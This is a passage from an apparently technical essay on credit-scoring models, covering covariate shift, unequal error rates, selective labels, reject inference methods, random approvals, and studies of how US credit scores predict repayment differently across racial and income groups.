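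Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately right in practice. This gives little assurance for a scorecard with eight to fifteen variables, and a model with more weights needs more data to estimate them. To score people unlike any it has lent to, a lender needs repayment outcomes for some such people, or a reason from outside its data to trust the formula.

The effect of having few examples from a group in the training data depends partly on whether that group's covariate values are also scarce. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that if group membership adds nothing to a prediction once the other facts are known, a lender could in principle train a model on white men alone and still predict accurately for everyone. The lender would need enough examples across the full range of covariates. They argue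 that representative data often matter most when group membership does add information. A representative sample also lets the lender test whether a model built mostly on one group works for another.

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) use a simulation to show how the two kinds of scarcity interact. They generated 20,000 artificial people in two groups, whose outcomes depended on two covariates and not on group membership. From the disadvantaged group's training data, they removed everyone below a threshold on one covariate, which cut the overlap with the test data from 100 to 20 percent. They used LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, and measured how often the simple model agreed with the original. The table gives the difference in agreement between the two groups,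 in percentage points.

| | 100% overlap | 20% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network without group membership | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Neural network with group membership | 0.18 | 4.46 |
| Logistic regression without group membership | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression with group membership | 0.08 | 2.2 |

These are gaps in the quality of explanations, and a faithful explanation of a bad prediction would score well. But Mhasawade and colleagues also compared the models' accuracy and found a similar pattern. As overlap fell, the accuracy gap between the groups grew for models that included group membership and stayed about the same for models that didn't.

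This is probably because the missing covariate values were still present in the other group. A model without group membership could use those cases for everyone, which was valid in this simulation. Once membership becomes a covariate, the disadvantaged group has no matching cases at those values, so overlap fails. Including membership therefore has a drawback, although it helps when applicants with the same file default at different rates depending on their group.

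### Unequal refusals from accurate predictions

Now suppose the lender knows the true default rate in each of its three bands. Then f(x) = m(x) everywhere and both groups' average errors are zero. It approves anyone with a risk of 10 percent or less, so it refuses only the high-risk band. The share of group a's good payers whom it refuses is

∫_{m(x) > c} [1 − m(x)] p_T(x | a) dx / ∫ [1 − m(x)] p_T(x | a) dx

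The formula no longer includes the prediction error, but it still depends on the group's mix. Of every 100 applicants in group M, 89.2 would repay on average, and the lender refuses 8 of these, or 9 percent. In group H, 84.2 would repay, and the lender refuses 48 of these, or 57 percent. If either group had the old borrowers' mix, the lender would refuse 9 percent of those who would repay. If group H once had that mix, covariate shift has raised this share from 9 to 57 percent without making any estimate wrong.

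The misspecified line looks much fairer by this measure. It predicts 11.8 percent for the middle band, so the lender refuses that band too. The lender then refuses 90 percent of group M's good payers and 89 percent of group H's, a gap of about 1 point, compared with 48 points under the exact model.

Economists call this problem inframarginality. A single cut-off treats marginal applicants, whose risk is right at the cut-off, the same way regardless of group. But error rates average over everyone on one side of the cut-off or the other, and most of those people may be far from it.

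The same problem affects a common test for discrimination, which compares how often approved borrowers in each group repay. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives a stylised example in which a lender approves everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. Approved borrowers repay 71 percent of the time in one group and 64 percent in the other. This suggests that the lender held the first group to a stricter standard, even though it applied the same threshold to both.

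Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, estimate each group's cut-off and risk distribution together. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, compare profits, since a lender that prices every loan for the same expected return should earn equally from each group, even if their risks differ. This comparison needs care if the lender demands a higher return on riskier loans.

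Gaebler and Goel propose inferring discrimination only when a group has both a lower approval rate and better repayment among approved borrowers. They prove that this test is correct if one group's share of the people at each level of risk only rises, or only falls, as risk increases. This condition, called the monotone likelihood ratio property, held approximately in an online lender's data for Black and white applicants and for Hispanic and white applicants, although the estimates relied on repayment by approved borrowers only.

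The three-band example does not meet the condition. If the groups are equal in size, group H makes up 50 percent of the low-risk band, 27 percent of the middle band and 86 percent of the high-risk band. The lender approves 40 percent of group H, of whom 9.5 percent default, and 90 percent of group M, of whom 9.8 percent default. Both halves of the test therefore indicate discrimination against group H, although the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone.

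When the condition does hold, Camp (2025) proves in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* that a calibrated model must have unequal error rates. The group with the higher default rate has a larger share of its good payers refused and a smaller share of its defaulters approved, at any cut-off that approves some applicants and refuses others.

Camp also finds a minimum size for the gaps. Either the groups' shares of defaulters approved differ by at least the same factor as their default rates, or their shares of good payers refused differ by at least the same factor as their repayment rates. In the earlier example with predictions of 5 and 20 percent, the groups' default rates are 8 and 14 percent, which differ by a factor of 1.75. The shares of their defaulters approved are 50 and 14.3 percent, which differ by a factor of 3.5, twice the minimum.

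New covariates might close such a gap, but training on more loans or choosing a better model form would not, because the predictions are already correct for the covariates in use. Suppose bank-account records split the high-risk band in each group into halves with default rates of 8 and 32 percent. The lender can then approve the safer half, which reduces the share of good payers refused from 9 to 4 percent in group M and from 57 to 24 percent in group H.

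However, better information does not always narrow the gap in error rates, and a gap does not prove that a lender has worse information about one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point in response to Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who hoped that requiring equal error rates would push model builders to collect better data on the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel's evidence comes from criminal justice, where they predicted new arrests for violence among defendants in Broward County, Florida.

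The predictions ranked both groups about equally well, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. But among defendants who were not rearrested, a much larger share of Black than white defendants had scores above the cut-off. Corbett-Davies and Goel then deliberately made the Black defendants' scores less informative by pooling low-risk and high-risk people. The error rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, which is only slightly better than chance.

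### Is the gap a harm of the model?

Corbett-Davies and Goel think it misleading to call a model unfair for accurately reporting differences in risk, even when past discrimination helped cause them. In their view, a lender should estimate risk as well as it can and treat equally risky people alike. Equalising error rates requires different cut-offs for different groups. To bring group H's share of refused good payers down to 9 percent, the lender in the example would have to approve about 84 percent of its high-risk applicants. One in five of these borrowers would default and, with the gains and losses assumed earlier, the lender would lose an average of $100 per loan. Alternatively, it could raise group M's share to 57 percent by refusing about 60 percent of the group's middle band, which would help nobody in group H.

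Calibration does not necessarily clear a lender of suspicion. A bank could score applicants by postcode alone and ignore their incomes and payment records. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default at similar rates, the scores will be calibrated for both groups, but the bank can still turn away creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. An auditor who finds calibrated scores and unequal refusals also needs to check what information the lender left out.

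In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) takes unequal error rates more seriously. She uses the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which here is the number of good payers refused for each defaulter approved. The ratio is 0.9 in group M and about 13 in group H. She argues that such a difference is an important reason to suspect unfairness, though it is not itself unfair. This is a sensible use of the measure, because a large gap could come from a wrong model, a missing covariate or a difference in risk, and we cannot identify the cause from the ratio alone. Camp similarly warns against treating the mathematical result as an excuse not to check a model for harm.

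Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they count a decision as biased when it fails to maximize profit. He proposes instead to study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them.

That objection is a serious one in lending. The lender refuses 48 good payers in every 100 applicants from group H, and they lose access to credit even though the model estimated their risk correctly. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that the best cut-off for a bank may not be the best one for society, and that different standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

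The cut-off and the groups' circumstances therefore explain the gap better than the model does. The 10 percent cut-off reflects the lender's gains and losses, but not how much a loan helps the borrower or how much a default harms them. At a cut-off of 20 percent, the model's predictions would be the same, but the lender would approve everyone and the gap would disappear. Unless it charged more or received a subsidy, the lender would then lose an average of $100 on each high-risk loan.

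## Models trained only on approved borrowers

The lender in the three-band example knew the default rate of its high-risk band even though it refused everyone in it. A real lender would not know that rate, because it learns whether people repay only by lending to them. Outcomes observed only for approved applicants are called selective labels. They create a gap between source and target for every scorecard, because the source is the people the lender approved and the target is everyone who applies. Whether this gap is covariate shift depends on how the lender chose whom to approve.

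### Recorded and unrecorded reasons for refusal

Write D = 1 for an applicant the lender approves and D = 0 for one it refuses. Labels are missing at random when, among people with the same recorded facts, approval has nothing to do with default:

P(D = 1 | x, y) = P(D = 1 | x)

If approval depends only on the covariates x, approved and refused applicants with the same x default at the same rate. The approved then differ from all applicants only in their mix of covariates, which is covariate shift. The condition's name, "missing at random", is confusing because the refusals need not be random. A lender that refuses every applicant who scores below 600 and looks at nothing else satisfies the condition.

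That lender still has an overlap problem because it has no past loans to people scoring below 600. Its model has to extrapolate to those scores, and covariate shift holds there only in the empty sense that Tasche described.

Labels are missing not at random when approval also depends on something unrecorded that is related to default. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. Staff telephone each of them and refuse 400 whose answers worry them, but nobody records the answers. Of the 600 approved, 5 percent default. Of the 400 refused, 15 percent would have defaulted, so the rate for all 1,000 is 9 percent. An identity in *Lost in the Funnel* (2026), applied to people with the same x, gives the size of the distortion:

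P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1) − P(Y = 1 | x) = Cov(Y, D | x) / P(D = 1 | x)

Here the covariance between default and approval is −0.024 and the approval rate is 0.6, so the default rate among approved applicants is 4 percentage points below the rate for all applicants. If the lender trains a model on the 600 approved loans and then drops the phone calls to save money, the model will predict a 5 percent chance of default for each of the 1,000 applicants. The lender will approve them all, and 90 will default instead of the 50 the model predicted.

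Kozodoi and colleagues list other ways that labels can become missing not at random. A lender may lose access to a variable that an earlier scorecard used, because of a new privacy rule or a change of data supplier. Staff may overrule the scorecard, as with the County Court Judgments. Changing the scorecard does not cause this problem if the lender has kept a full record of the old rules and the data behind them.

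### What the lender's records leave open

The default rate at x is an average over approved and refused applicants:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x, D = 1) P(D = 1 | x) + P(Y = 1 | x, D = 0) P(D = 0 | x)

The records supply every term except the default rate of the refused, P(Y = 1 | x, D = 0), and they place no limit on it. In the telephone example, the lender sees 600 loans, 30 defaults and 400 refusals. It would see the same records if the calls were useless and the refused would also have defaulted at 5 percent. Labels would then be missing at random, unlike in the original example, but no test on these records could distinguish the two cases. Without a further assumption, the overall default rate could be anything from 3 percent (no refused applicant would default) to 43 percent (all would). More applications would make the 5 percent estimate more precise but would not show how many of the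 refused would have defaulted.

Missing outcomes can also make it impossible to tell which of two models is better. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, imagines a population in which everyone has the same covariates and outcomes are visible for only a quarter of the people. Half of the visible outcomes are 0 and half are 1. Applied to lending, suppose one model predicts that everyone will repay and another predicts that everyone will default. Each is wrong for half of the visible cases. If all the hidden people would repay, the first model is wrong for 12.5 percent of the population and the second for 87.5 percent. If they would all default, these figures swap.

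A lender can at least state its assumption as a number. Mansouri limits how far the odds of the outcome may differ between hidden and visible cases with the same covariates. If the refused applicants in the telephone example have between half and twice the default odds of the approved, their default rate lies between 2.6 and 9.5 percent, and the overall rate between 4.0 and 6.8 percent. The true overall rate of 9 percent falls outside that range because the refused had more than three times the odds. The lender has to base the limit on knowledge of how staff made decisions, since it cannot be estimated from the loan records.

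### How reject inference fills the gap

Reject inference refers to methods that estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, so that a modeller can include those applicants in the training data. Each method uses an assumption in place of the missing repayment outcomes.

In parcelling, the modeller fits a model to approved borrowers, uses it to score refused applicants, and sorts both groups into score bands. Within each band, the modeller multiplies the default rate of approved borrowers by a chosen factor, then randomly labels that share of refused applicants as defaulters and the rest as repayers. The modeller then trains the final model on both groups. Parcelling works when the modeller already knows how much riskier the refused applicants are. In the telephone example, a factor of 3 would label 60 of the 400 refused applicants as defaulters, the correct number. If the phone calls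 had not helped predict default, the same factor would label 40 too many.

Reweighting by approval probability leaves refused applicants unlabelled. The modeller estimates the probability of approval at each x and weights each approved borrower by one divided by that probability. If the lender approved a tenth of a group of similar applicants, each approved borrower in that group counts as ten people. This importance weighting requires labels to be missing at random and every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. It has no effect in the telephone example because all the weights are equal.

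James Heckman's model of 1979 addresses labels that are missing not at random. Banasik and Crook (2005), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, explain its appeal to researchers who see selection as an omitted-variable problem, in which something missing from the data affects both approval and repayment. In the version for a yes-or-no outcome, the modeller writes one equation for each:

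D = 1 if γ·z + u > 0, and Y = 1 if β·x + v > 0

Here z stands for the facts used for approval, and u and v stand for everything unrecorded. u and v are assumed to be jointly normal with correlation ρ. If the unrecorded things that favour approval also make default less likely, ρ is negative. A modeller can fit both equations at once, as a bivariate probit, or work in two steps. The two-step method fits the approval equation to all applicants, calculates the average u among approved applicants with each z, and adds that average to the default equation as another covariate.

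A reliable estimate of ρ requires z to include a variable that affects approval but not default, such as whether the person applied in a month when the lender was short of funds and tightened its cut-off for everyone. Without such a variable, the estimate depends on the assumption that u and v are normally distributed.

Proxy performance adds outcomes for some refused applicants. The lender buys credit bureau data on those who borrowed elsewhere and uses their record on those loans. Ash and Meester (2002) tried this on business leases, and their estimates of the share of bad accounts were considerably more accurate than estimates that left out refused applicants. The method assumes that applicants who defaulted on another lender's loan would also have defaulted on this one, and that refused applicants who found credit elsewhere resemble those who did not. The second assumption is doubtful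 because another lender chose to approve the first group, and the data still has no outcomes for people whom every lender refused.

Self-learning uses a model's own predictions as labels. The modeller fits a model to approved borrowers, scores the refused applicants, labels those with the most confident predictions, adds them to the training data and repeats. This assumes that the patterns learned from approved borrowers also hold for refused applicants, and any early mistakes become training data for later rounds. Outcomes are also missing in fraud detection, where no one learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports better precision from including blocked payments, but warns that their inferred labels can pass on the old system's bias if it blocked payments based on information unavailable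 to newer models.

### Hand and Henley's objection

In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), David Hand and William Henley argued that reject inference cannot work reliably without information from outside the lender's records. A refused applicant's file contains x but not y, so it holds no evidence about how default depends on x among the refused. If a reject inference method improves a model, either the modeller supplied extra information or an untested assumption happened to be true.

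Reject inference is hard to justify for logistic regression. If labels are missing at random and the model has the right form, an ordinary fit to enough approved borrowers gives the right weights, and reject inference cannot improve them. If labels are missing not at random, the correction depends on a quantity that the records do not contain.

Defenders of proxy performance accept the argument and look for the outside information. Users of Heckman's model rely on a structural assumption instead. A more interesting reply is that the covariates of refused applicants can help if the model is misspecified. They show which kinds of applicants the lender will have to score, and Shimodaira's result implies that weighting the training data to match can improve such a model without any new outcomes. This allows modest gains when outcomes are missing at random, but it does not help when lenders refused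 applicants for unrecorded reasons.

Practitioners still disagree about whether reject inference helps. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, describes one camp that attributes any benefit to chance and another that expects moderate improvements. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the practical benefit questionable. Much of the older evidence is inconclusive because most researchers tested their methods on approved borrowers, the wrong population.

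### A test on randomly approved loans

Kozodoi and colleagues had a better test set, made up of small loans that the online lender Monedo gave to 1,967 applicants in Spain. Monedo approved these applicants at random, including people it would normally have refused. The researchers trained models on 39,579 ordinary loans and 18,047 refused applications, with 2,409 facts about each applicant. A default meant at least three consecutive months of delinquency. The default rate was 39 percent among ordinary borrowers and 66 percent among those approved at random. Monedo normally accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants, according to the paper. If the random and ordinary loans are otherwise comparable, these figures imply that between 73 and 84 percent of the people it usually refused would have defaulted.

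Their training method, bias-aware self-learning, is a cautious form of self-learning that extends *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019). It works in four steps:

1. Discard the refused applicants who look least like approved borrowers, for whom any label would be a guess, and those who look most like them, who would add little.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the approved, score a random sample of the remaining refused, and label only those with the highest and lowest scores. Add more defaulters than repayers, because the refused are probably riskier.
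3. Train a more flexible model, built from many decision trees, on the enlarged data.
4. Repeat until the model stops improving.

The table gives results on the randomly approved loans. Each default rate is for the applicants a model would approve, averaged over acceptance rates from 20 to 40 percent.

| Training method | AUC | Default rate among the approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the refused | 0.798 | 23.9% |
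| Label all the refused as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label the refused by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

At best, the established methods changed the default rate by less than half a percentage point, and several made it much worse. Bias-aware self-learning lowered the rate by 1.8 percentage points, or about 18 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans. Heckman-type models do badly when the old scorecard was accurate, because approval and default are then too closely correlated to separate. In a simulation, the Heckman model beat self-learning only when staff overruled more than 20 to 25 percent of the scorecard's decisions. Monedo's approvals were fully automatic, so its labels were probably close to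 missing at random, which favours methods other than Heckman-type models.

The larger gain came from evaluating models more accurately. A lender that tests a scorecard on approved borrowers tests it only on people who scored well on the old one. Kozodoi and colleagues' Bayesian evaluation adds rejected applicants to the test set and repeatedly draws their labels at random, using the default probabilities from an earlier scorecard. Someone with a 30 percent chance of default therefore counts as a defaulter in about 30 percent of the draws. The evaluator calculates the AUC, or any other measure, for each draw and averages the results. On Monedo's data, the typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011, and the error in the estimated default rate fell from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The old scorecard's probabilities are biased, but in the simulations even badly distorted ones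 gave better estimates than leaving out rejected applicants.

The published abstract by Kozodoi and colleagues reports gains of up to 2.07 cents per dollar lent from the training method, and up to 5.76 cents (5.67 in the preprint) from the evaluation method when a lender uses it to choose its acceptance rate. These figures depend on assumed loan sizes and interest rates. The preprint also reports a gain from evaluation of $29.27 on an average loan of $375, or 7.8 cents per dollar, which is inconsistent with its own maximum of 5.67 cents.

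This is good evidence that careful reject inference can help a little, though it comes from one lender with very risky applicants. The results are for all applicants together, not for separate groups. The method discards the refused applicants who look least like past borrowers, so it may do least for groups the lender has hardly ever approved. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, also object to blind extrapolation from accepted to rejected clients and label only the refused applicants who resemble people already in the data.

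### A German bank without random loans

Few lenders have a sample like Monedo's. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined the records of a German bank that had received 9,780 consumer credit applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. He began by reproducing, almost exactly, a reject inference study of the same data that he and his colleagues had published in 2013.

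The 2013 study used a shadow variable, a recorded fact that predicts default but has no influence of its own on approval. If this variable is distributed differently among refused and approved applicants who are otherwise alike, the difference must come from a difference in default risk, because the variable did not affect the decision directly. In principle, this shows how much riskier the refused applicants were.

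The study used the number of months at the current address, which had no detectable effect on approval, as required (p = 0.939), but also hardly predicted default. Bücker measured its predictive strength at 0.33, and he asks for at least 10. The original estimate implied that a good payer's odds of approval were 939 times those of a defaulter with the same recorded facts. Bücker's 95 percent range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and he does not guarantee that it has 95 percent coverage. The data are compatible with anything from staff who barely knew more than the scorecard to staff who could pick out almost every defaulter.

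None of the bank's other 12 characteristics could have served as a shadow variable. Only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, and the bank had used it to make decisions. Bücker proves that this problem arises whenever a lender's score makes the best use of every characteristic for predicting default, because any characteristic that improves the prediction then also affects approval. He also found that all six recorded characteristics influenced approval in 1.8 million applications made in 2014 to the American online lender Lending Club. A usable shadow variable would have to predict default in a way the scorecard could not represent, for example through a U-shaped relation that a linear score misses.

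If the bank judged applicants only by the 13 recorded characteristics, its labels are missing at random, however well its score predicts default. The records do not show whether it used anything else. Bücker describes the labels as missing not at random by construction because the bank refused the applicants it judged most likely to default, but that does not follow.

Reweighting would not fix the analysis. The bank accepted 63.4 percent of existing customers but only 6.5 percent of new ones, so a few new customers have to represent many others. The largest weight is 307, and the 4,000 weighted loans provide about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Leaving out new customers would help, but they are the people a lender most needs to know about.

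Bücker also applied a bounded assumption, similar to Mansouri's, to the 5,908 existing customers. It allowed good payers to be up to 1.65 times as likely as defaulters to be accepted when their recorded facts were the same. Nine scorecard weights had looked statistically significant among accepted borrowers, but under this assumption only the weight for the worst credit bureau class kept a definite sign at the 95 percent level.

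### How a wrongly refused group stays out of sight

When a model understates a group's risk, the lender approves people in that group, some default, and the defaults appear in the training data two years later. If the model overstates their risk enough that the lender refuses them, the lender never observes whether they would have repaid. Training on these selective labels therefore tends to correct mistakes in borrowers' favour but not mistakes against them.

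In the earlier example, the default rate among thin-file applicants fell from 13 to 9 percent when the newcomers' share rose to 60 percent. A lender with a 10 percent limit that still believed the first figure would refuse all thin-file applicants. It could then never observe the fall to 9 percent, so its estimate would stay out of date for as long as it kept refusing them. Newcomers, who default at 5 percent, would go without loans although they were good risks from the start.

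Retraining does not break the cycle if the new data come only from approved borrowers. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that it can lead as far from the right model as the permitted weights allow. In their example, put in lending terms, every applicant would repay. A tenth have a harmless trait, coded +1, and the rest are coded −1. The model multiplies this code by a single weight, which cannot be negative, and approves anyone whose score is at least zero. A lender that starts with any positive weight approves only the +1 applicants, sees that they all repay, and raises the weight to the maximum allowed. If it could see every outcome, it would set the weight to zero and approve everyone. The example is deliberately simple, with no constant term in the model, but it does not require the population to change.

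The population may also change in response to the model. Performative prediction studies models that alter the people they make predictions about. For example, applicants may pay down their cards to reach a cut-off, or a refusal may leave someone with little credit history. If outcomes are complete and the population reacts only mildly, repeated retraining settles on a model that suits the population it produces. Selective labels remove this guarantee. Valdrighi and colleagues address this by training the model against the worst default rates that refused applicants could have within a stated range. This keeps the model within a known distance of the one that full outcomes would give. The distance grows with the share of people refused and the width of the range, so the lender still needs some outside knowledge. In a simulated lending market, the method came close to retraining with all outcomes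 known.

Reject inference can make the cycle harder to notice. Bruno Scarone and Ricardo Baeza-Yates (2026) studied repeated retraining in *The Illusion of Improvement*. According to Bücker's summary, they found that reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of actual cases that a model identifies. For example, if 4 percent of a lender's borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is 96 percent accurate but identifies no defaulters.

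Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that groups with equal results among approved applicants may not have equal results among all applicants. One common test compares the share of good payers approved in each group. This test is useless on approved borrowers alone, because that share is 100% in every group.

Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions introduces a different error. If r is a group's refusal rate and ε is the average error in the predicted repayment of its refused members, the measured gap in repayment between groups is off by

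r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

Equal prediction errors for refused applicants do not cancel when refusal rates differ between groups. In the three-band example, the lender refused 60 percent of group H and 10 percent of group M, and the true repayment rates were 84.2 and 89.2 percent. If the lender understates the repayment rate of refused applicants by 5 points in both groups, the gap between the groups' overall rates will appear to be 7.5 points instead of 5. Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm adjusts for this error and rewards the lender for approving applicants whose repayment is uncertain. In partly simulated settings, it did about as well as an algorithm with access to every outcome.

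### Approving some applicants at random

The direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. Because the sample is random, its outcomes are representative of the group it was drawn from, regardless of any unrecorded information staff would have used to choose borrowers. The sample also restores overlap between the borrowers in the training data and the applicants the model has to score.

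A lender that still believes thin-file applicants default at 13 percent expects to lose $30 on each loan, given the earlier gain of $100 and loss of $900. It therefore expects to lose $12,000 on 400 random loans. If the true rate is 9 percent, about 36 borrowers default and the lender earns around $4,000. The standard error of the observed default rate is about 1.5 points, so 400 loans will usually distinguish 9 percent from 13. To discover that newcomers are the better risk, the lender must also record which borrowers are newcomers. It would then see about 12 defaults among 240 newcomers and 24 among 160 young locals.

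A lender that approves applicants at random loses money when its model is right about the people it would have refused, and may pass on the loss in higher prices. Of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved borrowers, about 1,300 defaulted, some 530 more than among the same number of its ordinary customers. Borrowers who default are left with debt and damaged credit records. Most of the benefit goes to later applicants with similar files. A competing lender that sees the repaid accounts in the credit bureau's records can also benefit without having paid for the experiment.

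Lenders can reduce the losses from approving applicants at random by restricting who enters the draw. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) limits the draw to applicants between clear acceptance and clear refusal, and considers three ways to choose among them. The lender can give each the same chance, favour those more likely to repay, or include only people whose range of plausible risk contains the cut-off. The last two save money but depend on the existing model. If that model's estimates for a group are wrong but have little uncertainty, the group's members will rarely enter the draw.

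Choosing the cases whose outcomes would be most informative can also reduce the number needed. Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayment outcomes by hiding the outcomes and then revealing those expected to be most informative. Revealing about 16 percent of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Revealing the same share at random removed 16 percent. Because the outcomes already existed, these figures do not include the cost of making bad loans to obtain them.

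Disagreements between human loan officers have sometimes provided similar evidence. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues, who formalised selective labels in 2017, put bounds on the missing outcomes by comparing decision-makers with overlapping populations. If strict and lenient officers see comparable applicants, the lenient officers' loans show how some of the people the strict officers refused would have repaid. A scorecard with a single cut-off removes that disagreement, so a lender that automates its approvals has a greater need for a deliberate random sample.

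## What loan data show about unequal errors and their causes

American credit scores make unequal errors. People with the same score default at different rates depending on their race, age and family background, and scores separate borrowers who repay from those who default less well in some groups than in others. Covariate shift, missing information or noise could cause both problems. Information is missing when people with identical files differ in some unrecorded way that correlates with group membership, while noise arises when a file holds too little to tell how risky the borrower is.

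A researcher can separate these causes by fitting a new, flexible model to the same borrowers. The new model faces no covariate shift because its source and target populations are the same. If the gap between groups closes, the old model was out of date or had the wrong form. If the gap closes only when the researcher adds group membership, the files probably lack information relevant to default. If the cause is noise, the predictions can be right on average in every group but barely distinguish defaulters from other borrowers in one of them. Most researchers who ran tests like this were not studying covariate shift, but their results are still relevant to it.

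### Same score, different repayment

For its 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve Board became the first to join a large national sample of credit records to demographic data on each person. Its staff took 301,536 records from June 2003, checked the same people's records again in December 2004, and added details held by the Social Security Administration. They then compared people with similar credit scores to see who had fallen seriously behind on a debt.

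Black borrowers, single people and residents of low-income areas did worse on average than others with similar scores. Asian, married and foreign-born borrowers, especially recent immigrants, did better. These differences remained after the staff controlled for other demographic characteristics, location and a rough estimate of income.

Immigrants are therefore a real case of the newcomers in the earlier hypothetical example. They normally start with a blank American credit record, whatever they have repaid elsewhere, so for some years their files look like those of young Americans, who tend to repay worse than average. The Board suggested collecting more data, such as rent, other regular bills and credit histories from the country of origin, which is the right remedy for missing information. The immigrants' low scores would also involve shift if their share of the short files had changed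 since the scores' builders collected their data, but the Board compared groups over only one 18-month period.

The Board's staff also refitted their own model on people of a single race to check whether any of its variables was standing in for race. This amounted to a direct test of covariate shift because it drastically changed the mix of training data. It had little effect on anyone's score, so the racial make-up of the training sample is a poor explanation for why Black borrowers defaulted more often than their scores implied.

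The result was different for age. When the staff refitted the model on a single age group, scores fell for young people and recent immigrants and rose for older people. The staff traced the change to one variable, the length of a person's credit history. The age mix of the training data can evidently affect a scorecard. This age-neutral model would also have further lowered the scores of recent immigrants, which were already too low given how well they repaid.

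Much better data now come from *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), first released in July 2025. The researchers linked the credit records of over 25 million people to census answers and tax returns, so they had people's self-reported race. They took each person's VantageScore in 2016 and checked who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt by 2020. The table shows the results for people with a score of 650.

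| Group | Fell 90 days behind within four years |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 54% |
| Parents in the top fifth by income | 43% |

The racial pattern also held among people with no late payments on their 2016 reports. It was strongest among people in their early to mid-twenties and shrank by age 30 as their credit files grew, but never disappeared.

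These errors favour the groups with lower scores. In 2020 the average score was 719 for White Americans and 621 for Black Americans, and Bakker and colleagues estimate that a score that also used the predictive information in race would widen the gap to about 130 points. A Black borrower with a score of 650 gets better credit terms than the average repayment of Black borrowers with that score would justify. This does not help the 39 percent who repay without trouble and whom a better-informed score might have rated higher.

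VantageScore's own test, published in 2022, found almost no racial difference at a given score. The company had no data on individuals' race, so it used the racial make-up of ZIP codes, which makes any difference look smaller. Suppose an analyst compares people with a score of 650 in two kinds of area, one where 60 percent of them are Black and one where 10 percent are, with the rest White. At the rates in the table, 55.4 percent fall behind in the first and 48.4 percent in the second. That difference of 7 points is half the 14-point gap between Black and White borrowers. Bakker and colleagues reproduced the company's result and found that the ZIP code method was the main reason for it.

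An out-of-date score seems unlikely to explain the pattern. Bakker and colleagues replaced VantageScore with their own predictions and found broadly the same thing, so they attribute the pattern to the information in credit reports rather than to any one formula. Using different scores, the Federal Reserve Board also found that Black borrowers defaulted more than their scores implied in 2003 and 2004, before the financial crisis. An error caused by a shift should depend on when the builders collected their data, so it would be odd for it to keep the same direction through so many changes of population and formula.

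Income, the obvious candidate for the missing information, explains only a small part of the gap in delinquency between Black and White adults. Their average income ranks differ by about 16 percentage points, and each additional point of rank is associated with a delinquency rate about 0.35 points lower. Income rank thus accounts for about 5.5 points of the 37-point gap, or 15 percent. Detailed measures of income and wealth together account for at most a third. These percentages describe the whole gap in repayment, not the smaller gap among people with equal scores, so they are only a rough guide to how much adding income to a score could help.

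### An online lender's rebuilt model

Coots and colleagues studied 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019 by a large American online platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had access to every variable in the platform's risk model, which researchers seldom get. The platform is not allowed to ask borrowers about race or sex, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses and sex from first names.

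Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so these figures would have differed even if it had priced loans correctly. But its targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest, which makes the low returns on their loans harder to explain.

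Borrowers' choices do not explain the gaps either. To check whether men and Black applicants were just better at turning down expensive offers, Coots and colleagues used 125,345 later applications to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. The differences between groups were much the same. The estimate requires some extrapolation because it applies a pattern learned from funded loans to people who never borrowed.

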